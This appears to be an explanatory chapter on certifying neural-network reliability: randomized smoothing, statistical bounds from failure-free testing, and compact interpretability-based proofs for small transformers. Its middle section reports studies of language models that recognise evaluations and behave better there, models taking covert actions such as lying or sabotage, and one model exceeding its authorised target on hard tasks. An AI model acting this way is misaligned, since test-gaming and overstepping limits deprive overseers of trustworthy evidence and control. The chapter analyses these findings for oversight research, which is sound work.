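Later work has improved on these figures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a ready-made denoising model in front of a ready-made classifier, without retraining either, and reached a certified accuracy of 71 per cent at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. Since the theorem holds for any classifier, it holds for the pair without a new proof. Certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy. The classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows the same set-up,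 gets 88.6 per cent of ordinary photographs right. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims a further improvement on ImageNet by training the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes.

### The loss in high dimensions

Many attacks make a tiny change to every colour value. If an image has d values and each changes by ε, the image moves a distance of ε√d. A radius R therefore covers such a change only up to R/√d per value. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists this conversion among the method's main problems. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. Changing every value by one step out of 255 moves the image a distance of 1.5, three times the radius at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71 per cent.

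Other kinds of noise do not solve this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a fixed change per value, any noise that works for every network must have a variance that grows in proportion to d, so the noise obscures the picture when d is large enough. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice among distributions that treat each value independently.

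For the ordinary distance, the upper limit on R with Gaussian noise stays near 5σ for images of any size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a limit that contains the factor 5/√d, but with Gaussian noise the other factor grows roughly as σ√d, so the √d cancels. Cohen and colleagues add that a higher-resolution image of the same scene withstands more noise, which allows a larger σ. But the same change to each value also covers a greater distance in that image, because it has more values.

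### Bounds from tests without a failure

The 49 per cent in the table is an estimate from 500 photographs, not a theorem. It has a margin of error of about 4 points and applies to photographs drawn the same way. Any claim about how often a system is right on unseen inputs needs this kind of sampling, which works just as well without the noise.

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row. When p is 3/n, that chance is just under 5 per cent, so an overseer who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3 per cent, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

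Cohen and colleagues' classifier could run three million times in less than an hour, but those runs would reuse a few photographs. A test of accuracy needs three million different photographs, each with a label that somebody has checked.

Engineers met this problem long before neural networks. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that this still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. They would therefore have to watch it run without failure for a billion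 hours before giving it an even chance of running for a billion more.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

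Running several systems side by side and having them vote doesn't shorten the testing. If three programs vote, and each fails once in a million runs independently of the others, two of them should fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable system.

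A developer's record helps only a little. If all ten earlier products met their target, and the overseer started with no opinion about the developer's methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. That chance is far too low to support a claim of one in a million.

Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far longer tests, but say the doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. I expect that more can be shown for short, independent queries to a language model than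 for flight control, though marking the answers still takes a lot of work.

### Tests that do not resemble use

The rule of 3/n also assumes that the overseer draws test cases from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. The overseer doesn't generate a deployed system's future inputs and so can't know their exact distribution, but randomized smoothing avoids this problem within its radius because the overseer generates the noise.

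Most mismatches between tests and real use are accidental. For example, a test set may contain too few night-time photographs, so the failure rate in use is somewhat higher than in the tests. A language model can create a mismatch that is not accidental if it can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests. The tests then leave out the cases in which it would fail.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, found that this happens to some extent. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as lying or sabotaging work. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent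 for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. The researchers then altered o3's reasoning and showed that thinking about being evaluated makes covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI gives the same warning in its own account of the study.

Mentions of being evaluated also rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent in a separate OpenAI training run aimed purely at capabilities, so training against covert behaviour is not the only cause. The models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved after guessing it correctly.

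Written reasoning reveals only part of what a model can detect, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats it as a lower bound. The paper describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models had to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript, so guessing would give 0.5. The best score was 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of a model acting as an agent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used *linear probes*, weighted sums of a model's activations that researchers fit to separate two kinds of input. In all six models it studied, a probe told test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7.

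A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the distinction. The probe may detect only the layout of test questions. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models respond mainly to surface cues, while those approaching 12 billion parameters reason more about the context. But even a difference in layout is a problem for the statistics, because it means that the test inputs were not drawn the same way as the real ones.

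### What recognition does to the bound

Suppose that a model would fail at a rate q in use, recognises a fraction r of its tests, and never fails in a test it recognises. It then fails in tests at the rate (1 − r)q, so n clean tests show only that

q < 3/((1 − r)n).

If r is 20.6 per cent, the bound rises by about a quarter, which an overseer could offset by running a quarter more tests. If r is 99 per cent, a claim of one in a million needs 300 million tests instead of three million. If r is 100 per cent, no number of tests is enough. Real models are not this consistent, so the formula gives too high a bound for any given r. A bigger problem is that the overseer doesn't know r, and a model's written reasoning gives only a minimum for it.

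OpenAI, for example, reports testing whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would go beyond its authorised target when facing a very hard or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0 per cent of cases. If such a test had 300 independent cases and no failures, the usual rule would put the failure rate below 1 per cent. But Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation much more often than Sol's. It also quotes Apollo Research, which concluded from its own tests of Astra that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. Six days after publishing its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic also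 reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did.

The 48 per cent for Sol still counts as evidence, because a failure in a test counts whether or not the model recognised the test. Recognition only makes clean results weaker evidence.

More realistic tests would help. For a model that only answers questions, an overseer can replay real requests from past users, which gives the model far fewer signs that it is being tested. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, since a test of whether an agent will break into a hospital's computers cannot use a real hospital.

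Another approach is to suppress the model's awareness directly. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, researchers reduced activity along directions they took to represent awareness of being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little, and its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of two earlier models. This is moderately reassuring, provided that the directions encode what the researchers think they do, an assumption that counting outputs does not require.

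## A small transformer whose accuracy is proved from an account of how it works

Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights and activations what algorithm it runs. Researchers who do this usually have to trust their own interpretation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use an interpretation in a proof without trusting it. The team worked out how some very small networks pick the largest of four numbers, then used that account to shorten a proof that the networks are usually right. A mistake in the account could have lowered the accuracy they were able to certify, but it could not have made the certified accuracy false.

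### The task and the network

The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. Unlike image classification, this task has an exact specification. There are only 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on all of them and compare each proof with the network's actual accuracy. Four was the longest list length for which the team could feasibly do this.

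The study used 151 networks, each trained from a different random seed on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. On average, the trained networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

The networks are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a list of items, called *tokens*, and uses *attention* to combine information from different places in the list. Language models alternate many layers of attention with layers of simpler units. These networks have a single layer, which computes attention once, and none of the simpler units. Each network has only 8,320 weights.

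The network first turns each of the four numbers into a vector of 32 values, which it looks up in a learned table, and adds another learned vector for the number's position. It then works out its answer at the last position:

1. It compares the last vector with each of the four vectors, using learned weights, to get four attention scores.
2. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This operation, called *softmax*, gives four positive shares that add up to 1.
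3. It averages the four vectors according to their shares and converts the result into a score for each of the 64 possible answers.
4. It adds some further scores that depend only on the last number, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Apart from softmax, all of this is multiplication and addition with fixed weights, so multiplying the weights together in advance can replace most of the network with three 64-by-64 tables. The *QK circuit* (for "query" and "key") lists the attention score for every pair of last number and attended number. The *OV circuit* (for "output" and "value") lists how much attending to each number adds to each answer's score. The *direct path* lists how much the last number adds to each answer's score by itself. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position.

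### Attend to the larger numbers and copy them

Gross and colleagues studied one network by hand and then checked that the same numerical patterns held in all 151.

The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, so the score hardly depends on the last number. It rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by one. Since softmax raises e to the power of the score, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the list (10, 12, 5, 11), 12 gets about 73 per cent of the attention, 11 gets 21 per cent, 10 gets 6 per cent and 5 gets almost nothing.

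In most rows of the OV table, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attending to 12 mainly raises the score of the answer "12". This copying fails for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only about 0.01 per cent of random four-number lists have a maximum that small. Position and the direct path have little effect. Setting the position part of the attention scores to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

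The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. This describes them well but doesn't establish how often a network is right. In the example, 27 per cent of the attention goes to wrong numbers, and someone still has to show that their contributions can't outweigh that of 12.

### A bound for any weights

The theorem that the team wanted has the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". Their proofs have two parts. C is a program that reads a network's weights and computes a number. Q is a mathematical argument that, for *every* network M of this design,

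C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running C on the trained weights then gives b. Because Q covers all possible weights, including random or sabotaged ones, C must establish from the weights any property it uses, such as the network's attention to larger numbers.

A program that always returns zero satisfies the inequality, but its bound is vacuous. C could instead run the network on every list and count the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Gross and colleagues looked for programs between these extremes. They measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in C, since Q is short by comparison.

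An account of the network helps because it suggests which details C can skip. Interpretability researchers often test an account by *ablation*, removing the parts of a network that the account treats as unimportant and checking whether the network still performs well. The experiment with position was an ablation of this kind, but it shows only that the network does well with one replacement, zero, which is not enough for a proof. The team's method, *pessimal ablation*, replaces whatever the account leaves out with its worst possible value, the one that does most to produce a wrong answer. If the network still answers correctly, it must also answer correctly with the actual value.

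For the direct path, C can find the widest gap between two entries in each row of its table and assume that the wrong answer always gains that much on the right one. This takes one pass through the table, whereas an exact check would combine each row of the OV table with each row of the direct-path table for all 64 answers, a total of 64³, or 262,144, sums. The assumption usually overstates the gain, since the widest gap may favour an answer that scores too low to win anyway. But the entries are small, about 2.5 on average, while a typical wrong answer is about 22 below the right one in the OV table, so the overstatement makes little difference.

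### From 16.8 million lists to a quarter of a million cases

Running the network on all 16.8 million lists takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact figure of 99.92 per cent.

The next proof is called *cubic* because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers. It relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the list (50, 31, 20, 7) and a wrong answer such as 31, the attention layer's contribution to that answer's lead over 50 is, ignoring position for the moment, a weighted sum divided by the total weight. The top of this fraction is exactly halfway between the tops for the lists (50, 31, 31, 7) and (50, 20, 20, 7), and the bottom is halfway between their bottoms. The fraction therefore lies between the other two, as 4/6 lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The direct path contributes the same amount in all three cases because the last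 number is the same. So if the network is right on both of the simpler lists, it is right on the original.

C therefore needs to check only *pure* lists, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. There are at most 64³ combinations of these three values, and for each the program tries the possible numbers of copies. It handles position by assuming the least favourable order.

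Suppose the largest number is 50, the last number is 7, and the network passes the check for 48 of the 50 possible other values when two copies are present. C can then count as correct every list that has 50 in one of the first three places and any of those 48 values in each of the other two. There are 3 × 48², or 6,912, such lists out of 7,500. C counts the remaining 588 as errors, even though the network may get most of them right.

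This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), four million times fewer than running the network on every list, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average. It uses very little of the account above, because the split into three tables holds for any network of this design and the only learned fact the proof uses is that position hardly matters.

### Avoiding triples

To do better, C has to avoid examining combinations of three values, which requires the rest of the account. According to the account, a number well below the largest gets almost no attention, so what the network would copy from it hardly matters. In the network the team studied most closely, attending to a wrong number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points, while the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. A number just below the largest gets about a third as much attention, so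 its relative effect is about 13 points, enough to outweigh a lead of 7. For a number three steps below the largest, the effect is only about 1 point.

The *sub-cubic* proof therefore sets a minimum gap between the largest number and the smaller ones, for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. It covers only lists that meet this gap, and assumes the worst about what the network copies from the smaller numbers. It counts all other lists as errors. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and in the network studied most closely they exclude about 7 per cent of lists before anything else lowers the proved accuracy.

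Finding the best gaps may take a long search, and a naive search takes longer than running the model on every list. But the search isn't part of the proof. C receives a table of gaps and confirms that each one works, as the checker did with the factors of 8051.

The best-known version of this proof takes about 2²¹ (2 million) operations and certifies an accuracy of at least 70.2 per cent. The variants below replace more of the exact steps with approximations. "Low-rank" means that C approximates a table as one row pattern times one column pattern and bounds the remainder.

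| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without "mean+diff" | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention table, cruder bound on the remainder | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, cruder bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
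| Attention table never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

0.0003 per cent is about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are probably the lists in which all four numbers are the same, except those that repeat one of the few small numbers the network fails to copy.

Most of the saving in computation shown in the table, a factor of four million, comes from the cubic proof, which needs little interpretation. Using the full account saves another factor of 16 but lowers certified accuracy by 25 points. The low-rank versions save nothing more at this size, although their attention calculations would scale better in larger networks. Avoiding triples also saves more as the number of possible tokens grows, and language models have tens of thousands, compared with 64 here.

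### Keeping a shared variable consistent

The *mean+diff* trick doubles the certified accuracy of the sub-cubic proof. It corrects the same kind of error that interval arithmetic introduced in the two-unit network by treating x as if it could be 1 and −1 at once.

Suppose that C needs the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can't afford to try every combination of x, y and z. Let each variable be 0 or 1, with these values:

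| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y), for x = 0 and x = 1 | 10, 11 | 0, 1 |
| g(y, z), for z = 0 and z = 1 | 0, 1 | 10, 11 |

The smallest possible total is 10, whichever value y takes. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g.

But f depends mostly on y and hardly on x, so we can replace f by its average over x, which is 10.5 when y = 0 and 0.5 when y = 1. The smallest value of this average plus g is 10.5. The difference between f and its average is never below −0.5, so f + g is at least 10.5 − 0.5 = 10, which is the exact minimum here. With 64 values for each variable, this method takes a few passes over tables of 4,096 entries instead of one pass over 262,144 combinations.

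The account of how the network works shows where to use the trick, because it identifies which quantities barely change with which variable. If the account is wrong about this, the inequality still holds, but the bound is poor. Gross and colleagues note that the trick can even make a bound worse when the variation expected to be small is large.

### What the proof relies on

The user has to trust Q, the arithmetic in C and the code that carries it out. C checks what it takes from the interpretation, the training process, the table of gaps and the program that finds the patterns in each table, so she doesn't have to trust those. C would return a very low number for a network that picked answers at random.

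Q is a written mathematical argument that no proof assistant has checked. The paper proves the cubic bound in detail but only sketches the proofs of several theorems behind the sub-cubic bound, so the 70.2 per cent figure is less well supported than the 95.3 per cent figure. Like the solver proofs for the aircraft networks, Q ignores rounding. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could bound the rounding errors in C and in the network, but they left this for later work.

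The specification requires less trust than usual because everyone agrees on what the largest of four numbers is, and the theorem defines accuracy as an average over all lists, each equally likely.

### Longer lists and other distributions

The team also trained 604 networks on longer lists or a wider range of numbers. For lists of 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and running them all would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took, by the paper's estimate. The cubic proof certified 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes. For lists of five and ten numbers, it certified 94.1 and 91.4 per cent. These results are better evidence for the method than the four-number case, because no one could have checked every input.

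A few thousand random tests would still have given a higher accuracy figure with much less effort. The sampled accuracy on lists of 20 was about 99.5 per cent. If the inputs in use are uniformly random, a statistical bound like those for image classifiers takes less work, is tighter, and has only a small chance of being wrong.

The proof is more useful when the distribution is unknown. C groups the lists by the largest number, the last number and how many others are smaller, then bounds the accuracy in each group. A user who expects a different mix of inputs can reweight the groups without running new tests. The guarantee also doesn't depend on whether the network can distinguish a test from real use, since C never samples its behaviour. But it doesn't cover inputs that the proof counts as errors. In the four-number task, the cubic proof leaves out nearly 800,000 lists on average, and the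 guarantee wouldn't apply if an adversary supplied only those.

### Shorter proofs and better explanations

Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter, and whether better understanding makes them tighter. They compared 102 proof strategies: running every list, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic versions. The sub-cubic versions combine ten ways of bounding the remainder of the attention table with five ways of handling the direct path, each with and without mean+diff.

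They measured understanding by *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of free values needed to describe the network's behaviour if everything the proof assumes about its structure is correct. Running the network on every list requires no assumptions about its structure, so all 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ lists are free, for a total of 2³⁰ values. The five tables used in the cubic proof have 12,800 entries, which matches the reported figure of about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs leave about 2¹² or 2¹³ free values.

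Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were generally shorter. The paper calls this correlation suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because unexplained dimensionality counts what a proof has to examine case by case, and examining cases accounts for most of a proof's length. The two would therefore tend to be correlated for any network. The difficulty with the OV table is more informative. The team had no account of how the network builds this table from its weights, and the table was also the part they could not find a way to check with less computation.

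They tested whether a more faithful account gives a tighter bound by using the natural variation among the 151 networks. The account treats the attention table as a single pattern, so it is more faithful when that pattern is much stronger than the next one. On average it was about 620 times as strong, but the ratio varied between networks. Among proofs that rely on this simplification, the bound was tighter where the ratio was higher. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio explained 41 per cent of the variation in the bound, and between 22 and 42 per cent in the further experiments. Here too the link is partly built in, because that strategy calculates its allowance for error from the strength of the remaining patterns. The networks also all learned nearly the same algorithm, so the test covers only a narrow range of faithfulness.

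Pooling all the strategies reverses the relationship, so that more understanding goes with worse bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs that use the most understanding also simplify the network most, and each simplification discards some detail. A fair comparison therefore has to be between proofs of the same length.

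With that restriction, the size of the bound could be used to grade explanations, which interpretability needs a way to do. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes into account many of the qualities of a good explanation. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Gross similarly presents his work as a test of whether interpretability helps people prove things they care about.

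A short proof of a tight bound is convincing evidence for the explanation behind it, because such a proof can't rest on a confused picture of the network. A loose bound or a long proof is harder to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, or nobody may have found a good way to turn it into inequalities. The mean+diff trick, for example, raised the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent without changing the explanation. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs produced no new kind of insight into the networks.

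### How small errors add up

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the larger computations left in the sub-cubic proof. To avoid it, the team split each matrix into its one or two strongest patterns and a remainder. C can combine the patterns exactly with little computation, but it needs a limit on how much the product of the remainders could change the attention scores.

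In the network they studied most closely, the product of the leftovers is harmless. The largest difference it makes between two scores in the same row is 1.85, while neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale. But C can establish this figure only by multiplying the leftovers together, which is the work it was trying to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger limits:

| Method | Limit on the difference |
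|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers together | 1.85 |
| Multiply the most that each leftover can stretch any vector | 43 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the leftovers | 2,732 |

With a limit of 43, C can establish which of two numbers gets more attention only if they are at least seven apart. A limit of 2,732 is several times the whole range of scores from 0 to 63, so C can establish nothing from it. The best method the team found reached a limit of 5.67, but it still multiplies some of the matrices together. A version that avoids this multiplication gives a limit of 97 and produced the certified accuracy of 31.6 per cent in the table of proofs.

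The limits grow because each entry in the product is a sum over many routes through the matrices. With 32 values at each of three joins, there are 32³, or 32,768, routes. Suppose every route contributes an error of size e with a random sign. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically about 181e. A proof that doesn't use information about the signs has to allow for all of them being the same, which gives 32,768e. Each further multiplication by a matrix of this size increases the ratio between the worst-case and typical totals by a factor of nearly 6, and a large language model has much wider matrices and many more layers.

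Replacing the real leftovers with random values of the same general size lowered the largest difference from 1.85 to about 1.31. So the leftovers contain some structure that the account misses, but that structure makes the errors slightly larger and doesn't explain why they stay small.

Gross and colleagues argue that the obstacles to compact proofs for larger networks are obstacles to understanding, so the proofs should improve as interpretability does. But they also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If so, a researcher could understand everything that can be briefly described about a network and still be unable to prove a useful bound.

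The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, is more pessimistic. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. But ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", and has turned to heuristic estimates, which assume that unexplained errors behave typically rather than as badly as possible.

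## Extending such proofs to other networks

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare their own explanation of networks trained to combine permutations with earlier ones. Two teams had already published rival explanations of these networks. Unlike the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, which only one team had explained, these networks have ReLU units.

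A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, and carrying out two in succession gives another permutation. The 120 permutations of five objects, with this rule for combining them, are called S5. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two permutations, x and y, using 40 per cent of the 14,400 (120²) possible inputs. Each network has a single layer of 128 ReLU units. Each unit adds a learned number for x to another for y and applies the ReLU. It then multiplies the result by a learned weight for each of the 120 possible answers and adds each product to that answer's score.

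### Rival explanations of the same networks

Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two permutations. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the networks multiply such matrices, but did not explain how the ReLU units do so. In 2024, Stander, Yu and colleagues argued instead that each unit responds to one fact about the combined permutation. For example, a unit may output zero when the combined permutation sends the second object to the fourth place, and otherwise raise the scores of all the answers that don't send it there. Many choices of weights fit this description, and some of them would make a network inaccurate.

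Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. With four objects, every rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron with one object at each corner. With five objects, the equivalent shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. The networks have learned the corners of such shapes. Each unit belongs to an ordered pair of corners, so a complete set for the five-cornered shape needs at least 25 units.

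To see how these units find the answer, choose a fixed direction and call a corner's position along it its height. For a proposed answer z, let g be the permutation that remains after undoing x and y, so that g moves nothing exactly when z is right. Apart from a constant factor, an ideal set of units gives z the score

sum of (height of b − height of b′) × s(b, b′),

taken over all pairs of corners in which b is higher than b′. Here s(b, b′) is −1 if g moves b′ to where b was, and ¼ if it doesn't. If z is right, every pair counts ¼. If z is wrong, g makes some corners change places, and they can't all move down, so at least one moves up (provided that no two have the same height). That pair counts −1 instead of ¼, and the score falls. The right answer therefore always wins.

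The score depends on x, y and z only through g, so the right answer's score exceeds the next highest by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs. Running an ideal network once is enough to find that margin.

This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw the networks learn the five-corner shape much more often than another four-dimensional shape. The other shape has at least ten corners and so needs 100 units.

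### A bound that holds for every explanation

Real networks only approximate the ideal one, so a proof has to allow for the difference. Wu and colleagues write an explanation as a string of symbols, π, which lists the shape, corners and direction that each unit supposedly uses. Their verifier V takes the network's weights θ together with π and returns a number. It has to satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ the true accuracy of the network, for every π, true or false.

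V first checks the claims in π that concern only the shapes, such as the claim that every permutation rearranges the listed corners among themselves. It then builds the ideal network that π describes and runs it once to find the winning margin M. Finally, it compares the ideal weights with the real ones and calculates, for each input, a limit L on how far the difference could favour a wrong answer. If M is 10 and L is 6, the right answer still wins by at least 4 in the real network. V returns the share of inputs for which M is greater than L. Pessimal ablation, used in the proofs about the largest of four numbers, allows for the worst case in the same way.

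If π is false, the ideal network that V builds will usually differ from the real one, so L will be large and V will return a low number. No explanation can raise the result above the true accuracy, because V calculates L from the network's actual weights. An overseer can therefore use an explanation from a rival research team, an automatic search or the system being examined, without first deciding whether its source is honest or competent.

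Wu and colleagues' automatic search for π included a fragile clustering step, so they ran the search several times for each network and kept the version that gave the highest bound. That bound is valid because every run produces a valid bound, whereas reporting only the best of several test samples would bias a statistical estimate.

If V accepted π without checking it, someone could write in π that the network is 100 per cent accurate, and V would return 100 per cent even if the network were useless. An overseer who relied on that result would be relying entirely on whoever wrote π.

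V itself stays in the trusted base and, like the proofs about the largest of four numbers, it ignores rounding.

### What the proofs established for S5

V guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to run a network on every input. The networks' true accuracy averaged 100 per cent.

Another 45 networks did not fit the explanation, and their bounds were about zero. In some, the direction that defines height varied between units, so the score no longer depended only on g. These networks also had larger weights and were less confident in their right answers, which suggests that training settled on a poor solution. In others, some pairs of corners had no unit. The remaining ten or so networks fitted the explanation but had bounds below 95 per cent. The reported averages imply that these bounds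 were typically between 54 and 77 per cent.

These networks were also accurate, so a bound of zero shows only that this explanation does not account for their accuracy. All 100 networks had the properties the two earlier teams had described. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their own understanding by trying and failing to prove useful bounds.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for Stander and colleagues' account, and it returned a bound of zero for every network. The ideal networks favoured the right answer, but by a margin much smaller than the allowance for error. Training new networks without a component that the account ignores did not help. Wu and colleagues did not write a verifier for Chughtai and colleagues' account, which leaves the ReLU units unexplained and so gives little help in shortening a proof about them. They accept that a poor bound is only weak evidence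 against an explanation, and in this comparison they both proposed the new explanation and turned the older one into inequalities.

Their criticism of the experiments behind the older explanation is stronger. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of their networks and found that performance changed as their account predicted. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the account cannot be true because the groupings of inputs it requires do not exist. The results followed the same pattern. Swapping the numbers looked up for x and y reduced accuracy to 1 per cent in the permutation networks and 4 per cent in the addition networks. Reversing the sign of one set reduced accuracy to zero in both kinds of network, and reversing the signs of both sets did not reduce it in either. So although the experiments could have refuted the account, they could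 not distinguish it from other explanations.

The threefold saving in time is small because the full check takes only two seconds. In principle, the saving grows in proportion to the number of permutations. But it depends on the explanation fitting the network, and Wu and colleagues found that the explanation did not fit 48 per cent of networks trained on permutations of four objects. It did not fit 78 per cent of those trained on A5, which consists of half of the permutations of five objects.

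### Addition as an area under a curve

In a transformer, the layers of simple units between the attention layers are called MLPs (for "multilayer perceptron"). In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP of a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but they had to run it on every pair of numbers to establish how the two were related.

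The network treats each number as an angle. For a few values of k, all multiples of 2π/59, it turns a into cos(ka) and sin(ka), does the same for b, and averages the results. The average points in the direction k(a + b)/2 (or directly opposite), which is half the angle that the network needs. The MLP has to double it. Yip and colleagues found that it does so by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

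with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit has its own value of φ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, so adding up the units gives roughly the whole area.

This interpretation lets us bound the error without running the MLP on any inputs. Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle exactly, and an absolute value. The curve for the absolute value is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width w whose height matches the curve at the rectangle's midpoint has an error of at most w²/2. This bound is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass through the rectangle widths covers all inputs. The computation grows with the number of units plus 59, whereas running every case would require evaluating all 512 units for each of the 3,481 pairs of numbers.

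In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the guaranteed error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the correct value, depending on k. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. The guarantee is still informative, because a limit of 100 per cent or more would allow the MLP to have no relation to the integral. But it is 11 to 16 times the actual error. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles crowd together on one part of the curve and leave gaps on the next, and nobody has found a quick way to account for this. The guarantee also covers only the MLP's output. The researchers did not turn it into a bound on how often the network adds correctly, and an error of half the signal could easily change an answer.

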